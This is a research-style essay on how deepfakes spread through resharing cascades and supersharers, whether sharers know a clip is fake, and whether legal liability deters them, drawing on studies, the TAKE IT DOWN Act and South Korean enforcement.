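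Deepfakes are mostly images and videos. If they spread like other visual content, a few accounts with large audiences will determine how far most of the successful ones go. In that case, what the owners of those accounts know matters much more than what a typical sharer knows. Deterring one of those owners could prevent most of a cascade, while deterring hundreds of ordinary followers might barely reduce it.

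### A simple model of resharing

The simplest model treats a cascade like a family tree. Let R, the reshare rate, be the average number of further shares that each share produces. One original post then leads to R shares on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, counting the original, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

With R = 0.9 the total is 10, and with R = 0.5 it is 2. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of new people to reach. Mathematicians call this model a branching process.

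Posts vary widely around this average. If the number of reshares follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, and R is 0.9, then 41% of originals get no reshares, while a little under 2% grow to 100 shares or more. Two posts that people are equally inclined to share can therefore reach audiences of very different sizes.

Two studies have compared the model with real cascades. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) reports an R of 0.46 for posts about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for a collection of web links from 2010, although the sampling favoured popular links. *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* (Luo, Hu and Sun, 2026) reports an R of 0.69 for a television talent show, 0.57 for a disputed self-defence killing and 0.75 for a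 film, all on the Chinese platform Weibo in 2018. All five figures are below 1, so these cascades would have died out without intervention.

However, these averages cover only the later generations of each cascade, where R had settled. In the talent show data, users wrote 33.5 million original posts, and fewer than 1% of them got any reposts. Those few received 56 million reposts, or about 200 each. Across all depths, each repost led to an average of only 0.18 to 0.25 further reposts, depending on the topic, so between 75% and 82% of all reposts came directly from the original post. R was probably higher in the later generations because only the posts that people most wanted to share got that far.

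A better formula counts direct reshares of the original separately, as S, and applies R only after that, so the average total is 1 + S/(1 − R). The table uses invented figures to show what happens if fear of prosecution stops one in five would-be sharers at every step. The last row is roughly based on the talent show.

| Cascade | Average shares with no deterrence | With one in five sharers deterred | Reduction |
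|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.9 throughout | 10 | 3.6 | 64% |
| R = 0.5 throughout | 2 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 150 direct reshares, then R = 0.25 | 201 | 151 | 25% |

Deterrence achieves most when R is just below 1, because it then removes a fifth of the reshares in every generation, on top of the reduction carried over from earlier generations. In the broadcast, most of the reduction comes from direct reshares, and stopping one of those prevents only a third of a further reshare on average. Stopping the original poster would have prevented all 201 shares. The same amount of deterrence among sharers could therefore contain a cascade with R just below 1 quite well but do little to a broadcast twenty times larger.

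The model also assumes that each share has the same prospects of spreading further, which is badly wrong for large accounts. When an account with ten million followers reposts a clip, the cascade in effect starts again. Goel and colleagues simulated contagion among 25 million accounts and found that large cascades could arise even with R below 1 if some accounts had vastly more followers than others. Most accounts in such a network are only a few steps from a very popular one. Their simulation still did not reproduce the full variety of cascade shapes in the real data.

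R also changes as a cascade grows. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, analysed 126,301 Twitter cascades with 3.7 million reshares and found that resharing fell as a cascade got older and deeper. For false rumours, the fall was steeper with age but gentler with depth than for true ones. They concluded that people follow the herd instead of collectively weeding out falsehoods. Even so, *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* gives an average lifetime of about 150 hours for false rumours and 72 for true ones, although most of the views may come much earlier.

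Recommendation feeds are a more basic problem for the model. These feeds show people posts from strangers, chosen partly by how many likes, replies and reposts they have. A video can therefore gain a million viewers without anyone resharing it. The branching model counts shares, so it misses those viewers, and a law that deterred every sharer might still leave a video with much of its audience. Only the platform can change what its feed promotes. The estimates of R above come from posts published between 2010 and 2018 and may be a poor guide to a service where most views come from the feed.

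### Supersharers

Some people also share far more than others. *Fake News on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Grinberg, Joseph et al., 2019) matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and tracked about 16,000 of the matched accounts. Of these users, 0.1% accounted for nearly 80% of shares of links to fake news sites, and 1% accounted for 80% of exposure to such links.

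Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) repeated the exercise for the 2020 election in *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter*, with a much larger panel of 664,391 voters. This time 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the panel, shared 80% of the fake news. Older people, women and registered Republicans were over-represented among them. The group's posts reached 5.2% of the registered voters on the platform. Its members seemed to retweet manually rather than use automation.

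If synthetic media follows the same pattern, the law could accomplish a lot by changing the behaviour of a very small number of supersharers, without reaching the millions who share a clip once. A supersharer who continues after a warning would also find it harder to deny knowing what she shared. But people who retweet political stories all day may be unusually committed to them, and perhaps unusually hard to deter.

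Both studies measured links to websites with a record of publishing falsehoods, and fake nudes or cloned voices may not have the same distribution. Someone who shares a fake nude of a classmate may do it once, to a few dozen people who all know her, and cause most of the possible harm.

### AI-generated posts on X

The largest studies of AI-generated material use X's Community Notes. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note publicly once people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful.

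Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that had received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to find the notes that mentioned AI generation, and on that basis classified 6,024 posts (7.33%) as containing AI-generated content. On average, these posts received 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts.

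Some of that gap could be due to the subject matter or the people posting, so the researchers ran a regression that controlled for topic, tone, media type, month, and the poster's follower count and other account details. The advantage shrank to a modest 15.9% for reposts, 19.3% for likes and 12.3% for views. By comparison, posts with a video received 46% more reposts than posts without any media in the same regression. The study was observational, so something it did not measure, such as how funny the posts were, might account for the remaining advantage.

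The AI-generated posts came from smaller but still large accounts, which averaged 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for accounts behind other misleading posts. A few very large accounts no doubt raise both averages. Accounts that posted AI-generated misinformation averaged 1.44 such posts in the sample, compared with 2.43 posts per account for other kinds of misinformation. The people who originate flagged AI content therefore look less like a small group of repeat offenders, although these figures don't cover who reshares it.

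*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) draws on about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts concerning images or videos, including notes that X never displayed. Most of the posts showed real pictures with a false description. AI-generated content made up 16% of the image pairs and 13% of the video pairs, and its volume was growing.

A post counted as viral if its total of likes, retweets and replies was in the top 1% for that month. AI images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as in the sample overall, and AI videos were 1.25 times as common. Real images and videos with false descriptions were slightly less common among viral posts than in the sample overall, at 0.91 and 0.97 times. If AI images make up 16% of all image posts, they make up roughly a quarter of the viral ones.

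Misleading posts with synthetic media got more of their engagement from likes, and less from retweets and replies, than other misleading posts did. Likes also dominate any engagement total. In the sample that Drolsbach and colleagues used, people liked posts about seven times as often as they reposted them. Calling a post "viral" because of its total engagement therefore means that it was popular, not that it spread from person to person. The distinction matters legally because someone who merely likes a fake nude has probably not published it under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even if the like causes the feed to show it to more people.

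Chrysidis and colleagues also found that the median time from posting to the first note was 11.7 hours for AI images and 11.3 hours for AI videos, about two hours longer than for real pictures with false descriptions. The first note is a draft that other volunteers have yet to rate. Raters reached agreement on at least one note for only 31% of the AI image posts and 36% of the AI video posts. Someone who shared one of these posts in its first few hours would usually have had no warning from this system.

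### What flagged posts leave out

All these figures describe posts that somebody noticed and wrote about. The 7.33% is therefore not the share of all posts on X, or even of all misleading posts, that use AI. A fake that fooled every volunteer is either missing from the sample or labeled as something else. The most believable fakes are the most likely to be missed in this way, which may partly explain why Drolsbach and colleagues found AI-generated misinformation less believable than other kinds. They had a language model rate the posts, and it placed 77% of the AI-generated ones in the lowest category of believability, compared with 62% of the rest.

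Flagging could distort the estimates of virality too. Volunteers see popular posts more often than obscure ones. If AI-generated posts are harder to recognise, as the slower first notes suggest, an AI post may need a larger audience than a mislabelled photograph before someone spots the problem. The AI posts in the sample would then be more popular on average even if AI content as a whole were not. Nobody can tell from these data how large the effect is. Vosoughi and colleagues could test for a similar bias using rumours that fact-checkers had not investigated, but neither study of Community Notes had a comparable sample of unflagged posts.

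Research on Reddit avoids this difficulty by classifying the images themselves. In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) applied automated detectors to 5,660 posts from five communities, including r/conspiracy and r/politics. Posts labelled as AI-generated but not as misinformation had the lowest average score, about 1,800 (Reddit's score reflects upvotes). Posts with neither label averaged 6,300, posts with both averaged 23,000, and posts labelled only as misinformation averaged 35,600. This suggests that what an image claims matters more than how it was made, though the misinformation detector agreed with human reviewers only about 80% of the time.

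The average chain depth of 26 steps for AI-generated misinformation in the Reddit data is almost certainly an artefact of how the researchers linked reposts. When they could not tell where a repost came from, they linked it to the post immediately before it in time, which turns any group of reposts into a chain. In all four categories the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if nearly every cascade were a single line.

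This research includes little synthetic intimate imagery. Chauhan and colleagues filtered out sexual images before they began. Community Notes correct misleading posts, and a fake nude that everyone knows to be fake may mislead no one while still humiliating the woman in it. Chrysidis and colleagues also had to exclude posts that were no longer accessible, so their sample could not include any image that X had already taken down. Much of the remaining sharing happens in private groups and direct messages, where researchers cannot count it. These studies therefore provide no measured reshare rate for the material that the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers.

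## Whether sharers know that what they share is fake

People who repost a fake in its first few hours have usually seen no warning on it. Unless the sender told them what the law requires them to know, they have to work it out themselves, and how hard that is depends on the fact in question.

### Synthetic, without consent, or false

A law may require the sharer to know that an item is synthetic, that the person in it did not consent, or that it is false or harmful. A sharer can easily know one of these without knowing the others. A man may realise that a nude is AI-made but believe that the woman sells such pictures of herself. A voter may realise that a video of a senator is synthetic but think it re-enacts a speech she really gave. Another voter may know that the senator never said those words but think the video was spliced together from real footage.

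For sexual images, consent usually matters most. The caption or forum often shows that the person pictured did not consent, though people who receive the picture later may see neither. With political fakes, sharers can usually tell that there was no consent, since nobody supposes that a candidate approved a video of herself taking a bribe. They are more likely to miss that the video is synthetic and that the bribe never happened.

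Experiments on deepfake detection test only whether people can tell that an item is synthetic, so they are more relevant to political fakes and fraud than to fake nudes.

### How well people recognise synthetic media

In older research, people did little better than chance at telling deepfakes from real media. *As good as chance* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with a margin of error that included 50%. Average accuracy was 52% for text, 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 36 studies of still faces, found an accuracy of 56.1%, which was reliably but only slightly above chance.

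Results for newer generators vary a lot. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. The viewers recognised as fake 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written prompt. However, the test included only six Veo clips, each chosen as the best of several attempts. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, asked 973 American adults to judge everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and they were right 62.5% of the time.

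Newer fakes can be easier to spot than older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on single portraits. Before any training, accuracy was 56% to 58% for images from StyleGAN2, a 2020 generator, and 75% to 82% for images made through GPT-5. The researchers suspect that people recognized the newer portraits as fake because they looked too perfect. If so, a forger might avoid this by asking for a badly lit snapshot. Training on the quirks of GPT-5 images raised accuracy on them from 82% to 94%, while general deepfake training barely helped.

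With audio, the bigger change may be in how people judge real recordings. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech. Some of the real recordings came from collections that did not exist in 2021, so the change in material may explain part of the drop. Fakes from commercial voice services were the hardest to recognise, with 61.3% identified correctly. People do even worse when they have to say whose voice it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

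A correct answer on a test with two options is not the same as knowledge, because guessing alone scores 50%. Suppose people truly recognise the answer in a fraction k of cases and guess evenly in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The 62.5% that Xue and colleagues measured gives a k of 25%, the older average of 55.5% gives 11%, and the GPT-5 portraits give between 50% and 64%. These estimates are crude because suspicion comes in degrees, but they suggest that people watching a good synthetic video usually don't know that it is synthetic.

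Participants in these tests were also told to look for fakes, and half of the items were fake. If 50 videos in a feed of 1,000 were AI-generated, a viewer as accurate as the participants in Xue and colleagues' study would suspect 31 of them and 347 of the 950 real ones. Only 8% of those suspicions would be right, so a court could hardly treat such a suspicion as knowledge.

Confidence doesn't reliably indicate accuracy either. The least accurate quarter of participants got 45% of their answers right but were, on average, 62% certain of them. Overconfident participants also said they were more willing to share videos they believed were human-made. This is only a correlation, and the researchers asked about sharing in a chat with family or friends. But it is consistent with a sharer making an honest mistake and feeling no need to check. Such a sharer has a complete defence under an actual knowledge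 standard.

Outside the laboratory, people have other clues, such as who posted the item and how absurd it is. The AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and colleagues collected from X were more often about entertainment than other misleading posts were, and few looked very believable. Many people who shared them probably knew they were synthetic. But they didn't necessarily know of anything unlawful, because most silly AI videos are legal.

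### Why people share falsehoods

Even people who could recognise a falsehood may share it without considering whether it is true. In the first experiment in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), about 1,000 Americans saw 36 headlines that had appeared on social media, half of them false. One group judged whether each headline was accurate, and another said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second group would consider sharing true headlines only 6 points more often. One false headline reported the arrest of 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. About 16% of Republicans in the first group rated it accurate, but 51% of those in the second would have considered sharing it.

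A later experiment with 710 people separated three causes of sharing false headlines. The researchers asked one group to rate each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it, and didn't ask the other group about accuracy. Of every 100 false headlines that people would otherwise have shared, they chose not to share about 51 once they had to think about accuracy. They still shared 33 that they believed and 16 that they had rated false.

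On these figures, a law that requires knowledge of falsity would reach about 16% of the sharing. It might reach more in practice, because courts infer what people knew from the circumstances, and a jury may not believe that anyone overlooked an obvious hoax. The 51% are a hard case for the law because they would have recognised the falsehood if asked, but had not formed any view of it when they shared it.

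The estimate depends on what people say they would share. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* argues that the wording of the questions could explain the gap between accuracy and sharing without any inattention. But Pennycook and colleagues also tried a prompt on Twitter. They sent private messages asking 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars to rate one headline, and the quality of the news sources those users shared afterwards improved.

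Habit is another explanation. In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) showed 2,476 people in four studies headlines with a simulated Facebook share button. The 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false headlines shared. In one study, having participants judge the accuracy of all the headlines before sharing any reduced the sharing of false ones only from 13% to 9%. The researchers concluded that thinking about accuracy does not deter habitual sharers.

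That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Transparent Replications re-examined the study in 2025 and, in *Report #12*, judged its evidence inadequate. One of the four questions about habits of sharing news had mistakenly asked about reading it. The study's analysis also found only that there was no detectable difference between the accuracy task's effect on habitual sharers and its effect on others, which could equally mean that the task helped everybody. Ceylan and her co-authors dispute how serious the problems are. In any case, the study did not measure what habitual sharers knew, so it doesn't show how many of them a knowledge standard would reach, though the number will be smaller the more automatic their sharing is.

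*Who knowingly shares false political information online?* (Littrell et al., 2023) surveyed 2,001 Americans in 2022, and 14% agreed that they share political information online that they believe "may be false". Believing that something may be false is closer to recklessness than to knowledge, so the proportion who knowingly share false information is probably smaller than 14%, although some people will have denied doing it. The figure also doesn't measure how much these people share, which may be a great deal.

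None of these studies used sexual images. It would be unsafe to apply the 16% figure to such images, because a man who forwards a classmate's fake nude to a group chat probably understands the main facts, whatever his motive.

### Labels, watermarks and notes

A platform can try to inform sharers by labeling an item "AI-generated", but the label gives them only one of the three facts, that the item is synthetic. A viewer who sees it on a nude still has to infer that the woman didn't consent, and a viewer who sees it on a political clip can't tell from the label whether the clip is satire or deceit. Researchers therefore distinguish labels about how an item was made from labels about whether it misleads.

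Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled content. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, reviews experiments with mixed results. Several found that labels help people recognise AI content. Others found that labels made people doubt true claims accompanied by AI images and more inclined to believe unlabelled misleading AI content. Someone who shares an unlabelled fake could then reasonably argue that he had relied on the platform to label AI content.

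Whether labels reduce sharing is less clear. The same review cites two studies from 2026 in which engagement with labelled content fell, and *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) mentions a similar result on TikTok. But in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a label on a news article about universal basic income made readers think the article was less accurate but had little other effect. If labels do shrink creators' audiences, honest creators also have a reason to stop disclosing.

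Labeling AI content without relying on honesty requires a technical way to identify it. Veo 3, for example, embeds a watermark called SynthID in its output. Viewers can't see it, so it didn't help the people Sarfraz and colleagues tested. Sharers learn of a watermark only if the platform reads it and displays the result, and many generators don't add one. Detection software can look for other traces, but Chrysidis and colleagues found that detectors had become steadily worse at telling AI images on X from authentic ones as the generators improved.

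Community Notes can explain what is wrong with a post in more detail, but they usually arrive late. In X's own early tests, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. An analysis after the full launch found no significant fall in engagement overall, probably because of the delay. A published note is still useful evidence against people who share the post afterwards. But about 39% of the notes on AI-generated images and 47% of those on AI-generated videos did not explicitly mention AI. Readers of those notes could learn that a post was misleading without learning that it was synthetic, and a prosecutor might have to prove that they knew it was synthetic.

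### Avoiding the truth

A knowledge standard gives someone who suspects a clip is fake a reason not to check before sharing it. Reposting the clip may become an offence once he finds out that it is fake, but if he doesn't check, he can say that he never knew.

The usual legal answer is wilful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A man whose friend writes "that's from one of those apps", and who mutes her before she can send the proof, may well meet both conditions. Someone who never wondered whether the clip was fake does not meet them, and neither does the viewer whose suspicions are right 8% of the time, unless something more specific has alerted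 him.

Recklessness covers more people because it requires only conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustified risk, not deliberate avoidance. Many of the 14% in the survey by Littrell and colleagues would probably count as reckless if the material were unlawful. But in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a defamation case brought by a public official, the Supreme Court held that a speaker is reckless about the truth only if he had serious doubts about it, and that failing to investigate is not enough. Under that standard, someone who shares without thinking is less likely to be liable than someone who has serious doubts and shares anyway.

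Some people who share things they are unsure about have decent motives. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter. Although they worry about misinformation more than most people, 24% were willing to share something that might be false. Asked why they shared claims they were unsure about, 38% said they wanted a second opinion. A person who sends friends a political clip and asks "is this real?" knowingly takes a risk, but a court might consider it justified. Wanting a second opinion would be a poor excuse for circulating a classmate's nude, because the sender could ask whether it was real without attaching the picture.

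### What a negligence standard would add

Under a negligence standard, failing to consider whether an item is false is no defence if a reasonable person would have considered it. The table applies the three standards to the causes of sharing that Pennycook and colleagues estimated, assuming that the law prohibits sharing the item and that what matters is whether the sharer knew it was false.

| Why people shared a false headline | Portion of sharing | Actual knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
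|---|---|---|---|---|
| They did not think about accuracy | 51% | Not liable | Not liable, as they noticed no risk | Liable if a reasonable person would have noticed |
| They believed it | 33% | Not liable | Liable only if they had serious doubts | Liable only if the belief was unreasonable |
| They thought it false and shared it anyway | 16% | Liable | Liable | Liable |

A negligence standard could thus cover up to four times as much of the sharing as an actual-knowledge standard, even if it excused everybody who believed the headline. The gain would be smaller for good deepfakes. Ordinary viewers misjudge more than half of the Veo clips, so a court can't fairly find that a reasonable person would have recognised one by looking at it. Liability would have to depend on plainer signs, such as a label, a boastful caption or an account known for parody. Jurors would also have to set aside their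 own knowledge that the clip is fake, which is hard.

The wider liability would burden cautious people. If the viewer with the feed of 1,000 videos shared nothing he suspected, he would hold back 347 real videos to stop 31 synthetic ones, and he would still miss 19 other synthetic ones. Most of the 31 would probably have been lawful too. People who share without thinking would not consider liability either. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about cautious people in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), where it required at least recklessness before a state may punish someone for making threats, because people unsure where the line is would otherwise hold back lawful speech.

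The harm this caution does depends on what people stop sharing. A genuine video of a minister taking a bribe may do no good if everyone who receives it is too afraid that it is a deepfake to share it. The public loses much less when someone doesn't forward a nude because they can't tell whether the woman agreed to its circulation, even if she had agreed. A standard close to negligence, like the one in the English offence, is therefore much easier to justify for intimate images than for political ones.

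## Whether the threat of liability deters individual sharers

People who know that a clip is an unlawful fake may still share it because they think they won't be caught or don't think about the law at all. The best measurements of how ordinary people respond to the threat of liability come from the campaigns in the 2000s against sharing music and films online.

### The American lawsuits

On 8 September 2003, the American record industry sued 261 people for sharing songs over peer-to-peer networks, where users copy files directly from each other's computers. Over the next five years, the industry sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to EFF (2008), a digital rights group that opposed the lawsuits.

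Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, recorded how many files 2,056 users of Kazaa, then the most popular network, offered for copying. They drew the sample from the 6,000 most active users and followed it from March 2003 to March 2004 without contacting anyone. The music industry announced in June that it would sue sharers, filed the first suits in September, lost a court ruling in December on whether it could obtain sharers' names, and began suing unnamed "John Does" instead in January.

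Most of the heavier sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90%. Most of the lighter sharers cut theirs by about two-thirds. The difference makes sense, because the industry had said it would target people with large collections.

These are big effects, but the study had no comparison group and ended five weeks after the last event, so it can't show whether they lasted. The paper, as quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012), includes a caveat that some users may have moved to other networks. People who stayed on Kazaa also used it more often after the December ruling. They may have felt safer, but the ruling came six days before Christmas, and many of them probably just had time off. Songs remained easy to find throughout because enough people still offered them.

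A telephone survey provides similar evidence. *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads* (Mark, 2004) reports that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% later that year. Some respondents had no doubt become less willing to admit downloading, but separate data from people's computers also showed fewer people running file-sharing programs.

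A downloader's risk of being targeted was only about one in 3,000 a year, since the survey's 14% amounted to about 18 million people and there were 30,000 targets in five years, or 6,000 a year. So a small risk with a lot of publicity can change behaviour, at least for some months. EFF argued in 2008 that file sharing had kept growing despite the lawsuits. That is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't deter people, since fast connections were spreading at the same time, but it suggests that the collapse of 2003 was temporary.

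### Sweden's law and France's warnings

In April 2009 Sweden made it easier for copyright owners to find out who was behind an internet connection. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compares the change in Sweden with the change in Norway and Finland, which removes any trend the three countries shared. Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. File sharing presumably fell by more than 16%, since the traffic included plenty of lawful use.

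After six months the effects had almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak. Swedes seem to have reacted at first to the risk they had read about, then noticed that hardly anyone they knew was in legal trouble.

Under France's HADOPI law of 2009, the agency of the same name warned people the first two times it detected them sharing files on a peer-to-peer network. They faced legal action only after the third detection. Two studies of the law reached conflicting results.

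Danaher, Smith and colleagues, in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared the four major labels' sales in France with those in a control group of European countries. They estimated that awareness of France's anti-piracy law raised iTunes sales there by 22% to 25%. The increase was larger for heavily pirated genres, which a general rise in the popularity of iTunes would not explain. The labels supplied the data. In a 2012 version of the paper, Danaher and colleagues disclosed that the IFPI, the record industry's international body, had paid Danaher to present the results to it, but they said they had done the research independently.

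Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, found no substantial deterrent effect in an online survey of 2,000 people. Of the respondents, 37.6% admitted to illegal downloading, and about 16.4% of those had received a warning (Boing Boing, *Study*, 2014). Arnold and his co-authors had predicted part of this result from the design of the law. If the first two detections carry no penalty, people can start sharing files and stop after the second warning, so the chance of detection does not deter them from starting, though it might make them share less. In the survey, the effect on how often people downloaded was negative but statistically insignificant. Respondents who knew more about the law and the alternatives tended to move to channels that the agency did not monitor.

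Both studies could be right, because one measured purchases and the other measured what people said about their piracy. The publicity may have led occasional pirates to buy some songs while committed ones switched to other ways of pirating. The sales increase also began before the agency had sent any warnings, according to a presentation on the French Ministry of Culture's website. A single survey cannot show whether the law deterred more people at first and fewer later, as in Sweden. The eventual penalties were mild. Of the 56 cases whose outcome the agency knew, the presentation lists 32 as convictions, with fines of €50 to €1,000, although one of the 32 was an acquittal.

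The NO FAKES bill's exemption for sharers who delete a clip once they learn the truth would create a similar free start.

### How sharing a fake differs from sharing a song

File sharers knew that hit songs were copyrighted, but they were less clear about the law. In a 2003 record industry poll, only 37% of people said it was illegal to make music available for free from a computer. Intellectual Property Watch's *Both sides claim victory in US music industry file sharing litigation* (2008) reports that by 2008 the industry put the share who considered free downloading illegal at 73%, though that is a slightly different question. Bachmann (2007), in *Lesson Spurned?*, cites studies in which most downloaders showed little awareness of doing wrong. Publicity about lawsuits can correct people's mistakes about the law, but they can't learn from it whether a particular clip is fake or whether the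 woman in it consented.

File sharers were also easy to catch. A Kazaa user left a folder of songs open for weeks, at an internet address that led to a paying subscriber. Someone who reposts a fake may use a throwaway account, live in another country or forward it in an encrypted chat.

The number of shares matters as well. If each share carries a probability p of legal action, then n shares carry a probability of

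1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a person who shares one item faces a 0.01% chance of legal action, a person who shares 1,000 items faces a 9.5% chance. Most people who repost a fake are much closer to sharing one item than 1,000.

Timing also makes deterrence harder. A file sharer who got scared and stopped after three months still prevented any later copies that others would have made from his folder. But by the time someone who reposted a clip reads about a prosecution and deletes the post, most of the people who were going to see the clip have probably already seen it.

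Forwarding a fake nude differs from sharing music in some ways that favour deterrence, though. Music fans got free music, while somebody who forwards a fake nude gets only a few laughing replies, so a smaller threat might deter him. The penalties include prison, and he may fear his parents or employer finding out more than he fears a fine. In a school, the victim can often work out who forwarded the picture. The threat could therefore deter a victim's friends and classmates more than the music figures suggest, and strangers less.

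### Prosecutions so far

James Strahler, an Ohio man, became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act when he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and sent one victim's co-workers videos that appeared to show her having sex with her father.

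Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced a man to 15 years in September. The sentence covers cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children as well as his offense under the Act. Publishing a fake of an adult carries at most two years, so someone who reposts one risks far less than 15 years.

Strahler was also hard to deter. Police arrested him in January 2025, and he received an order not to contact the first victim. They warned him again in April, but he continued until federal agents arrested him in June. Most of this happened before the Act took effect, but he was already facing criminal charges for the same conduct.

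Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* reviews the federal cases up to July 2026 and finds two other defendants, both charged by prosecutors in Brooklyn in May. One allegedly published at least 360 albums of fakes depicting about 90 women, and the other about 113 albums depicting some 50 women, several of whom were not public figures, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. The charges concern albums published since the Act took effect. If prosecutors prove them, both men published fakes for up to a year despite the new penalties. One of them hid his identity so poorly that the FBI could match his profile picture on the site to his driving licence records.

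None of the three is accused only of sharing a fake that someone else made. Prosecutors with limited time will naturally start with people who upload thousands of images. In June 2026 they also seized two website domains that had published hundreds of thousands of fakes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. But an ordinary sharer who followed these cases would have little reason to expect prosecution.

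A conviction does not always bring a harsh penalty. The first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake law had made and distributed explicit AI images of a teenage girl. He avoided jail in October 2026 after the judge found no malicious motive, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026).

### South Korea since the 2024 amendments

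South Korean police have gone after far more people. In their 2025 crackdown, they detected 1,553 deepfake offences, 35.2% of all the online sex crimes they found, and caught 3,557 people for online sex crimes of every type (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). In the first six months of the next campaign, which began in November 2025, they caught another 1,506 people, about half of them teenagers. The campaign targeted people who bought, possessed or watched illegal sexual material as well as those who distributed it (장, 2026, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*).

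A Korean who forwards a sexual deepfake therefore has more reason to expect a police investigation than an American does. Yet reports of the material keep rising. More than 17,000 deepfake sex videos had come before the media regulator for review by August 2026, already more than in all of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). Digital sex crimes of every kind had 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger in 2025, the most since the national support centre began counting in 2018, according to Jung's *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (2026).

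The penalties may still have deterred some people. The tools for making fakes became easier to use over the same period, and victims may have become more willing to come forward. The 2024 amendments also made possession and viewing offences, which gave police more crimes to detect. Adermon and Liang could compare Sweden with its neighbours, but no similar comparison exists for South Korea, where the total might have been much higher without the amendments. Still, if the new penalties had stopped most sharers, at least some of these numbers would probably have fallen.

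One recent arrest suggests why the threat of liability may not have deterred sharers. In September 2026 investigators arrested a serving Seoul police officer who had allegedly made more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew and distributed them through Telegram. Jung (2026) reports in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* that he did this for more than two years. That would mean he continued after the law changed, and a police officer would almost certainly have known about the change. Perhaps he thought Telegram would hide him. At a forum in August, police and officials complained that overseas platforms make offenders harder to punish.

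None of these counts shows what proportion of knowing sharers the law stops. To measure that, a researcher could show a legal warning to randomly chosen people who are about to share an item and compare them with people who see no warning. Pennycook and colleagues tested similar-looking accuracy prompts, but those made people think about truth, not punishment. Unlike a distant prosecution, a legal warning would reach people at the moment of sharing and might make some of them ask whether the woman had consented.

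### What deterrence does to a cascade

Suppose a fraction k of would-be sharers have the knowledge that liability requires, and the threat of liability stops a fraction d of them. The law then stops a fraction kd of all would-be sharers, and the reshare rate falls from R to R(1 − kd).

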